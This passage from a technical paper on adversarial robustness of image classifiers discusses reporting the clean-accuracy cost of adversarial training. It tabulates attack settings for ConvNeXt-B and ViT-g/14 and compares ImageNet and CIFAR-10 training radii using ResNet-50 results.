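Bunzel recommends that papers on robustness report the clean accuracy lost relative to normally trained networks. A comparison between data sets also needs the details of the attack. The table lists these details for three of the networks above, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

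| Item | ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B, CIFAR-10 | ViT-g/14, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | L-infinity | L-infinity | L-infinity |
| Radius | 4/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Resolution at the point of attack | 224 | 32 | 336 |
| Largest RMS change | 4/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Clean accuracy | 75.9% | 93.6% | 83.9% |
| Matched clean baseline | 82.6% | None | None |
| Final training radii available | 4/255 and 8/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |

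Only ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet has a published baseline that can be used to measure the drop in clean accuracy. A matched baseline should have the same architecture, pre-training, training data and input resolution, and be tested on the same images. It should also be trained enough to reach its normal accuracy, since an undertrained baseline makes the drop look smaller than it is.

Comparing the drop in clean accuracy between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet requires results at several training radii, because the drop grows with radius at different rates for different models. Doubling the ImageNet radius from 4/255 to 8/255 roughly doubles the drop for MadryLab's ResNet-50, from 13.7 to 28.2 points, but increases it by only about 60% for ConvNeXt-B.

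A sweep can also identify radii that reduce clean accuracy equally on two data sets. MadryLab's ResNet-50 loses 8.3 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In the sweep by Salman and colleagues, a ResNet-50 on ImageNet loses 6.7 points at 2/255 and 11.9 at 4/255, so by interpolation it would lose 8.3 points at about 2.6/255. For this architecture and these recipes, the customary ImageNet radius of 4/255 therefore reduces clean accuracy more than the customary CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255.
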